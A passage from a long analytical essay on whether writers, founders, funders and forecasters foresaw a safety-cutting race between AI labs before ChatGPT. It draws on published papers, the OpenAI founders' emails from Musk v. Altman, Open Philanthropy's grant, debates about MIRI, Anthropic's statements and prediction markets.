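These early texts are not all independent of one another. Shulman was an author of those from 2009, 2010, 2011 and 2013. Armstrong co-wrote two of them, and Bostrom used the 2013 model in his book. Tomasik cites all three men.

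### Promises not to race

In January 2017 a group of AI researchers and others met at Asilomar in California and agreed on a set of principles for AI. The "race avoidance" principle is that teams developing AI should cooperate actively so that they do not cut corners on safety standards. It shows that the group had thought about the problem, but not whether they expected labs to race. They could have adopted it because they expected a race, or because they expected labs to cooperate and wanted them to keep doing so.

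OpenAI went further in its Charter of April 2018. It wrote that it was concerned about late-stage AGI development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate ...". It promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared OpenAI's values, cared about safety and came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

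The Charter's warning came from a company that could itself become one of the racers. The only probability in the Charter applies to the arrival of AGI, not to a race. The Charter also warns only about "late-stage" development, which limits what it can be said to have foreseen, because a hurried chatbot release in 2023 need not belong to that stage. The promise suggests some optimism, since it would have little point if OpenAI had been certain that it and its rivals would always race.

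In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued that companies might already have too little incentive to develop AI responsibly and that competition could make this worse. Each company might prefer that all of them be careful, but hesitate to be careful if the others were not.

"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" (2019) listed five things that make companies more likely to cooperate. It helps if they trust one another to cooperate, if they all gain a lot when everyone does, and if they all suffer badly when nobody does. It also helps if a company loses little by being careful when others are not, and if a careless company gains little from the caution of the rest.

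"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" describes the labs' later conduct better than the other texts from before 2020, because its racers are companies and the harm it describes is that they develop AI less responsibly. But Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote only that competition "could create" such a problem, and that finding out whether it would occur needed much more work. They asked how the answer would depend on the number and kind of developers and the kind of system. If the labs had cooperated after 2022, the paper would have seemed just as good a prediction, since much of it explains how they could cooperate.

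### Summer 2022

In the last months before ChatGPT's release, writers began to treat competition between AI companies as a fact. In July 2022, Ajeya Cotra published the essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. One of its premises, which she named "racing forward", is that AI companies will try hard to train the most powerful models they can, and will not pause before those models could defeat humanity.

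Cotra correctly described who would race and an important part of how they would behave, but she assumed racing in order to work out what might follow if companies also took only basic safety measures. The word "likely" in her title applies to an AI takeover under these conditions, so quoting the title as a prediction that companies would probably race misreads it. Cotra may well have found the premise plausible, which would have given her more reason to choose it, but authors also choose premises because they are simple or because the consequences would be terrible.

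The blogger Scott Alexander wrote about the same companies in a post released as audio by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) on 9 August. He observed that two of the biggest AI safety teams worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, which he also called the two biggest companies advancing AI's capabilities. He compared this to a world in which oil companies and environmental activists go to the same parties. He suggested that people who feared AI should perhaps be more hostile to the companies building it, or campaign for regulation.

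He then gave reasons against this. According to a summary in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), one reason was that criticism would mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful companies, so reckless ones would get there first. Another was that a slowdown would mainly affect the United States, which would then fall behind other countries. His post therefore covered both the race between companies and the race between countries.

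Alexander's argument works only if other developers would continue while the careful ones slowed down. Because it depends on a prediction about those other developers, it is better evidence of what he expected than a warning alone would be. But that prediction was about the companies and countries that would not slow down. Someone could accept it and still expect DeepMind and OpenAI to keep their own precautions.

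### Three weeks after ChatGPT

Grace's essay appeared on 22 December 2022, 22 days after ChatGPT's release and on the day that SiliconANGLE relayed the news of Google's "code red". Holden Karnofsky's *Racing through a minefield*, published the same month, described a dilemma for AI developers, who should move slowly because the technology is dangerous, but quickly because someone less careful might otherwise get there first. The user peterhartree (2022) linked to Grace's essay on a forum the day after it appeared and recommended Karnofsky's as a recent post to read with it.

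Neither essay counts as foresight if the cut-off date is 30 November 2022, but both do if it is the end of that year. Karnofsky treated competition as part of the problem that developers face, whereas Grace doubted that developers were in an arms race at all. Somebody could therefore use the later date and cite only Karnofsky to argue that everyone had seen the race coming, or only Grace to argue the opposite.

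Grace explained her doubt with a series of simple games. In the first, two players each own ten units and may build a weapon for one unit. A player who builds alone takes everything the other owns and gains nine units overall. If both build, each wastes one unit. Building is better whatever the other player does, so this is a true arms race.

She then supposed that any attempt to build might destroy everything both players own. At a 50 per cent risk, a player who builds alone loses one unit on average, compared with zero if neither builds. But if the other player builds, a player loses six units on average by building too and ten by holding back. Each player's best choice is therefore to do whatever the other does. With the same payoffs, a player should always build if the risk is below 45 per cent and never build if it is above 90. Between those figures, there are two stable outcomes, one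 in which both players build and one in which neither does.

Grace says the numbers are invented, but they illustrate a real disagreement. People who expected a race because of the large prize assumed developers would see the risk as low, or at least expect others to build anyway. Grace thought developers who understood the danger would have much less reason to hurry.

In one of her later examples, she also assumed that half of one side's safety work helps the other side. A player may then do best to put all its effort into safety, even if its rival puts everything into speed. In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, a team's precautions don't help its rivals, so a team that expects to lose has less reason to take any. How much reason labs have to race therefore depends partly on whether they can use one another's safety research.

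Grace wrote that she had discussed these questions for many months, so some of her views were probably older than ChatGPT, but readers can't tell which ones from her essay. The essay includes some earlier material, such as a summary of Alexander's August post. It also quotes Steven Byrnes, another writer on AI risk, who thought that regulation to slow AI research would fail because politicians, voters and businesses all like new technology. Anyone checking would need to find his original comment to know whether it came before the cut-off.

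The right cut-off also depends on the claim. ChatGPT's release is a sensible cut-off for someone who says they foresaw Google's scramble to respond. But nobody knew in December 2022 that OpenAI would shorten its safety tests in 2025, so if Karnofsky or Grace had specifically predicted that, it would have been foresight even though ChatGPT was already out.

### Who expected restraint?

Someone who expected developers to be careful would probably have written about topics such as medical uses of AI or the design of safety tests, rather than about a race. Finding such expectations requires other search terms, such as "safety standards", "moratorium" or "professional norms".

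Tomasik's essay on future suffering quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who compared AI to nuclear fusion, where researchers treat the containment of reactions as one of their main problems. Russell thought it "seems inevitable" that control and safety would become central to AI too as the field matured. His prediction is more confident than anything Shulman, Armstrong or Bostrom wrote about the likelihood of a race. A reader in 2014 could reasonably have taken it as a reason to expect more caution over time, though it does not rule out racing, because a field can care a great deal about safety and still cut back on it under pressure.

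Other writers pointed to past examples of restraint. Alexander noted that the European Union's ban on genetically modified organisms and US restrictions on nuclear power had effectively stopped those industries. Tomasik listed successful bans on biological weapons, chemical weapons and blinding lasers, but he also quoted the legal scholar John McGinnis, who thought in 2010 that a global agreement on AI-driven weapons would face insurmountable obstacles. Grace added human cloning, which few countries pursue even though it might make them more competitive, and genetic researchers' voluntary pause in the early days of recombinant DNA.

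These examples show that a large reward does not always lead to a race, but neither Alexander nor Grace predicted that AI labs would hold back. Their examples also differ from AI in ways that could matter. For instance, governments enforced many of the bans, whereas the Asilomar principle and OpenAI's Charter relied on the developers themselves.

### The texts compared

None of these writers gave a probability that AI labs would race, so the table has no column for one. Several described what a race might look like, and a few expected a race or the pressure that would cause one. The last two rows date from after the cut-off.

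| Text | Who races | How they race | Type of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2008 (draft 2006) | Unspecified developers | A less careful project finishes first | Warning |
| Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2010 | Unspecified competitors | Trade safety for speed | Warning |
| Chalmers, 2010 | The United States and foreign powers | Refuse to stop AI research | Tentative forecast, no date |
| Shulman and Armstrong, 2011 | States | Accept a higher risk of accidents to gain a lead | Analysis |
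| Armstrong and colleagues, 2013 | Any number of teams | Lower their safety level | Assumption of a model |
| Tomasik, 2013–16 | Mainly governments | Skimp on safety | Possibility |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Projects of any kind | Put speed before safety for fear of a rival | Analysis |
| Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015 | Companies and nations | Take more risks before a rival does | Survey of others' arguments |
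| Sotala, 2016 | Companies, mostly as users of AI | Hand over more decisions to AI | Forecast of pressure, no date |
| Asilomar principle, 2017 | Development teams | Cut corners on safety standards | Norm |
| OpenAI Charter, 2018 | AGI developers, including OpenAI | Leave no time for precautions | Warning and promise |
| *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, 2019 | Companies | Develop AI less responsibly | Warning |
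| Cotra, July 2022 | AI companies | Train stronger models without pausing | Assumption |
| Alexander, August 2022 | Companies and countries | Overtake those that slow down | Argument against slowing down |
| Karnofsky, December 2022 | AI developers | Hurry to stay ahead of careless rivals | Description of a dilemma |
| Grace, December 2022 | Companies and countries | Build dangerous AI before a rival does | Doubt that a race exists |

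## What do private records and past decisions show?

Private messages can show what people expected more clearly than published warnings do. They often have a practical purpose, such as hiring a researcher or raising money, and people rarely plan a budget around a future they do not believe in. A decision that requires sacrifice can be even better evidence. In November 2015, while planning the lab that became OpenAI with Sam Altman, Elon Musk wrote in an email that if he really believed AI might be the biggest near-term threat to human existence, "then action should follow belief". The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) lists the email among the exhibits from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

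Private records can also mislead. Lawyers choose which messages to show a court, and people avoid writing about delicate subjects. In a December 2018 message in Habryka (2024), *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman offered to talk to Musk about fundraising and hardware but preferred not to put either in an email. One reader of that collection, who had seen leaked emails from similar companies, thought executives discuss power by phone and hardly ever discuss ethics. Another called this overstated, since Musk and Altman had both read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the founders had evidently talked at length. Emails can show what someone expected, but if the important conversations took place in person, the absence of an expectation from the emails is weak evidence that nobody held it.

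### "Someone other than Google"

On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start a Manhattan Project for AI, with some sort of nonprofit holding the technology for the world. Musk replied two hours later that this was probably worth a conversation. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces both messages from the court documents.

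In the email, Altman firmly predicted only that somebody would develop AI whatever anyone else did. This is not a prediction of a race, because one company can develop a technology without rivals, and Altman worried that Google would be that company. But he then proposed founding a lab so that Google would not finish first, which fits the definition of racing. The email is therefore strong evidence that he was willing to join or start a race in 2015.

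It is much weaker evidence that he expected labs to rush out products and shorten their safety tests. He promised that the project would comply with all regulation and "aggressively support" it, and a month later he told Musk that safety should be a "first-class requirement". He may have expected a race in which at least one lab stayed careful.

People who are about to enter a race can predict it more easily than anyone else. A shopkeeper who plans to undercut the shop across the street can predict a price war without any special insight into the grocery trade. Altman's belief that nobody could stop AI was also partly self-fulfilling, because it gives everyone who holds it a reason to go ahead. An early statement by a founder of a frontier lab therefore deserves less credit as foresight than the same statement by someone who took no part in the race.

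### Three years of emails about Google

The competition for staff began before OpenAI announced itself. On 11 December 2015, the day of the announcement, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind, Google's AI lab in London, would make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers". He proposed raising each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Greg Brockman, another founder, later wrote that they had raised salaries by $100,000 the day after the launch. When Brockman asked in February 2016 how much to offer new recruits, Musk told him to offer more, because without the best people OpenAI would "get whipped by Deepmind".

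That month Musk also gave one of the few numbers in the emails. He thought the chance of DeepMind creating "a deep mind" would probably pass 10 per cent within two or three years, though perhaps not 50 per cent. Like the figure in OpenAI's Charter, this is the probability of an invention rather than of a race. But he concluded from it that OpenAI needed a "high sense of urgency".

Some of the founders' other expectations came true for reasons they had not given. In January 2016 Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, warned Musk that OpenAI's plan to give its research away was "actually very dangerous". The sender's name is redacted in Habryka's collection, but The Verge identified him from a trial exhibit. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research chief, told his colleagues that the lab should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was right for now, partly because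 it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup." So the founders privately expected the lab to become more secretive, but Sutskever's reason was that somebody unscrupulous might copy the work and build an unsafe AI, not that a competitor might sell a better product.

The emails also link competition to OpenAI's turn towards profit. In December 2016 Musk told colleagues at his company Neuralink that making OpenAI a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move", because DeepMind was moving fast and OpenAI felt less urgency. In July 2017 he sent Brockman and Sutskever a news story about China's AI plans and suggested that it was another reason to change course. Brockman replied with a three-stage path in which OpenAI would remain a nonprofit until the end of 2017, in 2018 become a for-profit company that also made hardware, and then turn into a government project on a date he marked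 with two question marks. Like most of the early published writers, he expected governments to play a large part.

By 2018 Musk no longer expected a close race between labs. In January he wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google", and in February he left its board. Shivon Zilis, who worked for him, texted him that month that a good future was very unlikely unless someone slowed Hassabis down, and Musk doubted that he could. In December he wrote that, without a dramatic change in execution and resources, OpenAI's chance of being relevant to DeepMind and Google was 0 per cent, "Not 1%".

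Musk feared that one company would get far ahead in AI, whereas after 2022 several labs were close enough to keep pushing one another to move faster. His departure is consistent with his forecast, but he had also quarrelled with the other founders over control of the company in September 2017, so the forecast may not have been why he left. Nobody can check his 0 per cent estimate, because it assumed that OpenAI would not find more resources, and it did. In October 2020 Altman told him that OpenAI could not compete with DeepMind "without many billions of dollars" and that Microsoft was still the best way to get them.

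### Brockman's email and Brockman's notes

The clearest private statement about the dangers of racing is in Brockman's reply to Musk of 31 January 2018. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote, adding that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race". He also wanted custom chips, a massive data centre and 900 staff by the end of 2020, up from about 40 at the start of 2017. He believed that OpenAI was on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years. Brockman understood the danger, but he expected OpenAI to be able to avoid it while growing very fast.

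He was writing to a donor who had just threatened to withdraw. He put these remarks under the heading "Moral high ground", which he called OpenAI's biggest tool, and added that OpenAI must try its best to remain a nonprofit. His private notes from the preceding months are less high-minded. *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes him asking himself in September 2017, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In November, after he and Altman had assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, he wrote that if they were "doing b-corp" three months later, "then it was a lie".

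Brockman's notes suggest that he wanted OpenAI to expand partly to get rich, a motive that had nothing to do with Google and that he was unlikely to mention to Musk. They make it harder to treat everything OpenAI did after 2017 as a response to competition. If the founders also wanted to be rich, a prediction that rivalry would push the lab towards profit deserves less credit. But Musk's side had every reason to quote the most damaging lines, and people write things in a diary that they never act on.

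### What the trial settled

The verdict in Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI does not make the emails stronger or weaker evidence of what the founders expected, because the jury ruled only on whether he had sued in time. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had missed a three-year limit. They did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit origins, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). DW adds that the jury's role was advisory, that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict and dismissed the claims, and that Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

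The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Musk's lawyers paid $5,000 an hour as an expert witness, testified that the "winner take all" struggle over AI was itself a threat to humanity, SecurityWeek reported. The judge had warned the lawyers not to let the dangers of AI sidetrack them. In earlier testimony on 2 December 2025, Russell recalled Hassabis telling him that the labs "were in a race that they couldn't pull out of", according to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*.

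Russell was speaking three years after ChatGPT, and the quoted passage gives no date for the conversation. The passage is good evidence that by 2025 at the latest Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, felt trapped, but it doesn't show that he had seen the race coming. To show that, we would need a diary entry or a message from before the cut-off date.

### A board seat for $30 million

In March 2017 the charitable funder Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years. Open Philanthropy's director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its work on safety and governance with one other member. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected the main benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. It wanted to be close to the few companies that were trying to build transformative AI, did leading research and employed the best people, and it named OpenAI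 and DeepMind as the two that fitted best.

One reading is that the funder expected a race and bought influence over one of the competitors. If transformative AI arrived within 20 years, it wrote, OpenAI would quite likely be "an extraordinarily important organization", with far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. Its grants reflected this judgement. In October of the same year, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017), it gave Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, $3.75 million over three years, an eighth of what it gave OpenAI.

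On the other reading, the funder did not expect OpenAI to drive a race. It described OpenAI's leaders as sharing its values and its concern about the risks. It had disagreed with their early emphasis on distributing AI widely, but no longer knew of any clear disagreement. The funder acknowledged in its explanation that most of OpenAI's work was on advancing AI, and the grant was for general support, so the money could pay for that work. A funder who feared that OpenAI would speed up its rivals would have had to count this as a drawback of the grant. The funder mentioned neither this drawback nor a race in its explanation.

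That omission would be stronger evidence if Open Philanthropy had written freely. OpenAI's staff reviewed the text before publication, and few organisations would announce a partnership by warning that their new partner might start a dangerous race. Open Philanthropy also wrote that it would be "prohibitively difficult" to communicate all its thinking about the size of the grant.

An outsider can't use the size of the grant to work out how likely the funder considered a race without knowing how much the funder valued influence over OpenAI. Suppose that influence would be worth $1 billion to the funder if labs raced, and nothing if they did not. Spending $30 million then makes sense as long as the chance of a race is above 3 per cent. If the influence would be worth only $50 million, the chance has to be above 60 per cent. Open Philanthropy said that it was willing to invest a lot for "a relatively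 small chance of very large impact", so its reasoning was closer to the first case.

Hoffman (2017), a critic at the time, proposed another motive in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. He thought that if the money did not matter much to OpenAI, the lab must be getting the approval of a respected safety funder instead. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Tax returns among the trial exhibits make his premise doubtful. They show that OpenAI had revenue of about $33 million in 2017, so a yearly instalment of $10 million would have been about 30 per cent of it. OpenAI could use the money, though it may also have valued the approval.

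Open Philanthropy also disclosed personal ties. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, advised the funder and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy could have made the grant because it trusted these people, without any forecast about the industry.

One private message helps to choose between the readings. In September 2017, six months after the grant, Zilis told Musk what Altman had said about OpenAI's plans to become a for-profit company. According to her message, Karnofsky was "irked" by the move and might offer more money if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit, and Altman mentioned $100 million. Musk heard this third-hand, from people who were negotiating with one another. If it is accurate, Karnofsky was unhappy with a change that would later help OpenAI to race. The change may have surprised him, or he may have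 feared it all along and wanted the board seat to prevent it.

The evidence best fits a funder who expected OpenAI to be one of the leading labs and hoped it would be careful. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a defender of the grant recalled that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance. The defender rejected the idea that OpenAI might not have existed without the grant, and remembered Altman's attitude as an open invitation, with no pressure to accept. Even if this account is right, it concerns what the grant did rather than what the funder foresaw.

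### Was MIRI racing too?

Some of the people who warned about a race had plans to win one. Wei Dai, who had argued with Yudkowsky for two decades, wrote in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025) that around 2013 MIRI itself planned to build a world-altering "Friendly AI", an AI whose goals are good for humanity. Dai thought this was reckless because a small team could never be sure it had found every hidden safety problem, and success would have given a few people enormous power. He also argued that the plan "predictably inspired others", including DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race.

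His evidence for this influence is an article about DeepMind's founders. Shane Legg learned of the idea of AGI from a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and co-founded DeepMind in 2010 after Yudkowsky introduced him to the investor Peter Thiel.

Steven Byrnes took the other side, describing his comment as three quarters honest opinion and one quarter devil's advocacy. He separated MIRI's attempt to build an AI from Yudkowsky's efforts to draw attention to the subject. He counted the introduction to Thiel among those efforts, and thought MIRI could have tried to build an AI without it. He said he would be surprised if Hassabis had founded DeepMind to beat MIRI, and guessed that Hassabis saw MIRI as a safety group that would never build anything powerful. Byrnes accepted that publicity about powerful AI had probably brought such AI closer, but said the publicity had also helped create the field that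 tries to make AI safe.

The OpenAI emails support Byrnes on this point. Altman and Musk wanted to beat Google, and they had read a book about the dangers of AI. Neither man needed to believe that MIRI was about to succeed. MIRI's ideas may have reached them through DeepMind and through the warnings, but the emails give no sign that its plan to build an AI worried them.

Dai's word "predictably" also needs a dated record to support it. He quotes his own 2004 advice to Yudkowsky's institute to put more resources into highlighting the dangers of unsafe AI and to explore other approaches, such as increasing human intelligence. The quote proves that he opposed the plan early. But in it he did not predict that the plan would attract competitors, and he recommended the kind of publicity that, on Byrnes's account, did more to speed up the race.

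Oliver Habryka, who had compiled the OpenAI emails, disputed Dai's description of the plan. He had spent several hours a week with MIRI's researchers for about a decade. He remembered them wanting to make technical progress on alignment, build a public research field and help key decision-makers think more clearly. He saw a large difference between planning to take over the world with an AI and advising whoever builds one to use it to prevent a catastrophe. But he knew less about a period of four or five years when MIRI kept its research confidential. After rereading the old debates, he was also more willing to believe that some people had argued for simply building a Friendly AI.

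Dai and Habryka may both remember correctly, because they mostly describe different years. Dai was describing debates more than 12 years earlier, before Habryka knew MIRI well. One participant thought MIRI had changed its aim around 2016, from building an AI that would govern the future to building a more limited one that would stabilise the world. Another asked an AI research tool, which dated the change to 2014 or 2015.

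Dai's text originally described an AI that would "take over the world", but he softened it after the discussion. A participant called jessicata had found him a passage saying that Yudkowsky usually spoke of MIRI, "or at least, a functional equivalent", creating Friendly AI. Dai remarked that what had been common knowledge on LessWrong just 12 years earlier now needed evidence that was hard to find.

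People seldom write down what everyone around them already knows, so a widely shared expectation of a race between labs could have left few written records. But someone who remembers a belief as common knowledge may overestimate how many people held it. Habryka objected to treating MIRI's alleged plan as an established fact. The passage jessicata found supports Dai's account of Yudkowsky's hopes better than it supports Dai's claim that everyone knew of them.

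### Anthropic's "always"

Labs also make retrospective claims about themselves. On 21 October 2026 Dario Amodei, by then Anthropic's chief executive, replied on X to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticised the company over a leaked draft of an AI safety bill. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "always" pursued a "race to the top", in which a company that builds the technology responsibly raises the standard for the industry. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), he added that this works only for a company at the frontier.

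This is hard to reconcile with the assurance Ruben Bloom remembers getting from Anthropic employees in 2022 that the company would not push the frontier. Public documents from the time partly support his memory. In a March 2023 essay on AI safety, Anthropic wrote that it had trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in the spring of 2022 and had put safety research ahead of releasing it. The company also generally did not publish its work on capabilities because it did not want to speed up progress.

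Anthropic had a chatbot months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so holding Claude back was costly. That suggests the company meant what its employees told Bloom, at least about releases. But the same essay argued that safety research requires work on frontier models. A company can try to stay close to the frontier without moving it forward, so Amodei's strategy is compatible with the restraint of 2022 as long as another lab leads. The two conflict once Anthropic's own model is the best.

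When Anthropic announced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, it hoped that such policies might create a "race to the top" if other labs adopted them. The idea of influencing rivals by example is therefore at least that old. But Anthropic began in 2021, and a document from 2023 cannot establish its strategy in its first two years. Minutes or letters to investors from 2021 would be better evidence of whether this was "always" the strategy. They would also show whether the founders planned to lead the field or only to keep up with it.

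Amodei defended the company with decisions rather than old statements, listing nine that he said had cost Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. The most striking was to delay the general release of its Mythos models, which it had in February 2026, until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Until then, only a few partners who defend computer systems against such attacks had access. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months. He also mentioned its role in a Californian AI safety law and its strict safeguards against biological weapons, which rivals sometimes use to sell their own products against Anthropic's. He conceded that the company could have handled some of Calvin's criticisms better.

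Anthropic kept Mythos, its best model, from most customers for four months, which a company that cared only about being first would not have done. But it also dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally in February 2026, and it could still use Mythos to build its next model while delaying the release. The delay is therefore good evidence that Anthropic was not racing to release models, but weaker evidence that it was not racing to develop them.

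Critics read Anthropic's conduct differently. The LessWrong user CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, inferred a "revealed strategy" of racing to build the most capable AI that Anthropic thinks it can control, then pausing to use its lead for alignment research. CA23 thought the lead would probably be less than a month, too short for the plan to work, but credited Anthropic with probably improving some competitors' safety practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, called Anthropic a "frustrating company" that does some admirable things at substantial cost and others that deeply disappoint him.

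Amodei chose nine decisions that support his account, and a critic could choose nine others. A fairer test would list every time since 2021 that Anthropic had to choose between speed and caution, and count how often it chose each. Only Anthropic could draw up that list, because nobody outside the company heard about some of those choices.

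## What do forecasts, surveys and prediction markets record?

Numerical forecasts need less interpretation than emails and grants, which show what people expected only after a reader has allowed for their motives. In 2021, anyone who expected AI labs to race could have given a probability on a precise question on a forecasting site, which would have recorded the question, the probability and the date. Hardly anyone seems to have done this. Most surviving numerical forecasts from before ChatGPT are about what AI would be able to do, when, and how much it would cost to train.

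### Forecasts of what labs would do

Metaculus, a website whose users forecast events and earn points for accuracy, has a few questions about how labs behave. One is about OpenAI's promise, in its Charter, to stop competing with a project that is close to building AGI and help it instead. *Will OpenAI have triggered its 'Assist Clause'* (2023) asks whether OpenAI will have done this for another lab by the start of 2026 or 2031. The question opened on 24 April 2023, almost five months after ChatGPT's release. At one point the forecasts were 3.3 per cent for 2026 and 15 per cent for 2031.

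OpenAI's promise takes effect only when a rival is near AGI, so a user who expected AGI in 2045 would have answered close to zero even if they trusted OpenAI completely. These low figures are therefore not necessarily forecasts of racing. It would have been better to ask what OpenAI would do if a rival came within two years of AGI.

In *Will the listed AI companies/labs have merge and assist clauses*, the users jleibowich and will_aldred (2023) asked which labs would have such a clause on 1 January 2025, a question that is easier to settle. Seventeen people made forecasts. The answer was yes for OpenAI and no for Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Anyone can check this in the companies' published policies, but those policies don't show whether OpenAI would keep its promise.

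On Manifold, people use play money to trade shares that pay out if an event happens, so a share's price works as a probability. Manifold's *Will OpenAI announce that they are cooperating with Deepmind, Anthropic, Meta* is about whether OpenAI will announce, by 2027, an agreement with a rival specifically meant to prevent a race. The price stood at 62 per cent, apparently with 19 traders.

Traders in other markets were less hopeful. Those on Manifold once gave a 12 per cent chance that OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would announce a pause in large training runs for safety reasons before 2026, and later a 3 per cent chance. They also once gave a 10 per cent chance that OpenAI and Anthropic would merge by the end of 2025, and later a 1 per cent chance. The Metaculus page for a question by NMorrison (2023) lists another question, about whether a leading lab will have no internal safety team.

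| Question | Probability | Forecasters | Opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI helps a rival under its Charter before 2026 | 12, 3 and 1% at different times | 27 by late 2025 | April 2023 |
| The same before 2031 | 25, 15 and 12% at different times | 27 by late 2025 | April 2023 |
| A leading lab has no internal safety team | 64% for 2026, 37% for 2030, 20% for 2036 | 35 | Unclear |
| OpenAI agrees with a rival to prevent a race by 2027 | 62% | About 19 | Unclear |
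| A leading lab announces a safety pause before 2026 | 12%, later 3% | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI and Anthropic merge by the end of 2025 | 10%, later 1% | Unclear | Unclear |

None of these questions can be dated to before 30 November 2022. The sites' archives may contain older ones, so this doesn't prove that nobody asked earlier. But anyone who says forecasters had long expected the labs to race would need to point to one.

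There also seems to have been no market on whether Anthropic would weaken its Responsible Scaling Policy, although traders had more than two years to open one. The closest is Manifold's *Will any LLM released by EOY 2025 be dangerously ASL-3*, which uses the policy's own definition of a danger level and resolved to yes on 23 May 2025. Traders could get this right by following what AI models could do, without any opinion on how Anthropic would respond. I.M.J. McInnis was therefore using a figure of speech when he described the weakening as "priced in", and there is no price history that could support or contradict him.

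### Why there are so few

Forecasting sites need resolution criteria, which are rules set in advance to determine whether a forecast came true. These are hard to write for a company's conduct. A 2022 question about whether OpenAI would halve its testing time would have had to state how long the tests took then, which outsiders did not know. When OpenAI did shorten its tests, the public learned about it from a newspaper's sources.

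Resolution criteria that are easy to apply may not measure what a question is meant to track. Manifold's *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* copies the wording of a Metaculus question about a safety pause. It counts any announced pause in all training runs above a certain size, however short, so an announced pause of one afternoon would count but an unannounced pause of three months would not. Two people who discussed a possible market on whether Anthropic's security commitments would force it to pause ran into the same difficulty, as one of them did not know whether Anthropic would tell the public.

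The page for that copied question shows a probability of 50 per cent and no traders. Manifold displays 50 per cent until somebody trades, so the figure doesn't reflect anyone's forecast. A reader who finds the page years later could easily report that traders had put the chance of a pause at 50 per cent.

A company can also change the rules on which a question depends. At the start of 2025, 421 people took part in a forecasting survey run by the AI Digest. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, helped analyse the results. One question was whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could persuade people, from medium to high. The typical answer was a 40 per cent chance. In April OpenAI removed persuasion from its safety framework, so the organisers could not score the question. The revision would interest someone looking for signs of a race, but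 the organisers had not asked anyone to forecast it.

Another reason for the shortage of questions about the labs' conduct is that people who followed AI mostly wanted to know when machines would reach human level and how well they would do on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. *Through a Glass Darkly*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, of which only 56 were about AI. One of those 56 did concern conduct, asking whether Google or DeepMind would give outside programmers access to a large language model before April. It was an ordinary product question with an obvious answer once the date had passed. Because the shortage has so many other explanations, it is weak evidence that nobody expected a race.

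### Training costs as a substitute

The cost of the largest training run is easier to measure than the labs' motives. If labs race, they will probably spend more on training than they otherwise would, so old forecasts of spending might show whether people saw the race coming.

In her 2020 report on when transformative AI might arrive, Ajeya Cotra expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion by 2025. Two years later, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 people, including 80 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions), to forecast dangers to humanity and signs of technological progress. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the largest training run of 2024 was $35 million. Participants in Yudkowsky's 2025 thread quoted both numbers, and Hadshar confirms them in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* by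 quoting Cotra's report and the tournament's records. The tournament stopped accepting changes on 31 October 2022, 30 days before ChatGPT's release, so its forecasts can't have benefited from hindsight.

Epoch AI's estimates let us check both forecasts. Using two methods, Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, cost about $490 million to train. In Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, a chart of Epoch's data up to July 2026 still shows the most expensive known training run in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Cotra's forecast was therefore too high by about a factor of two, unless a lab has kept a more expensive run secret, which she thought likely.

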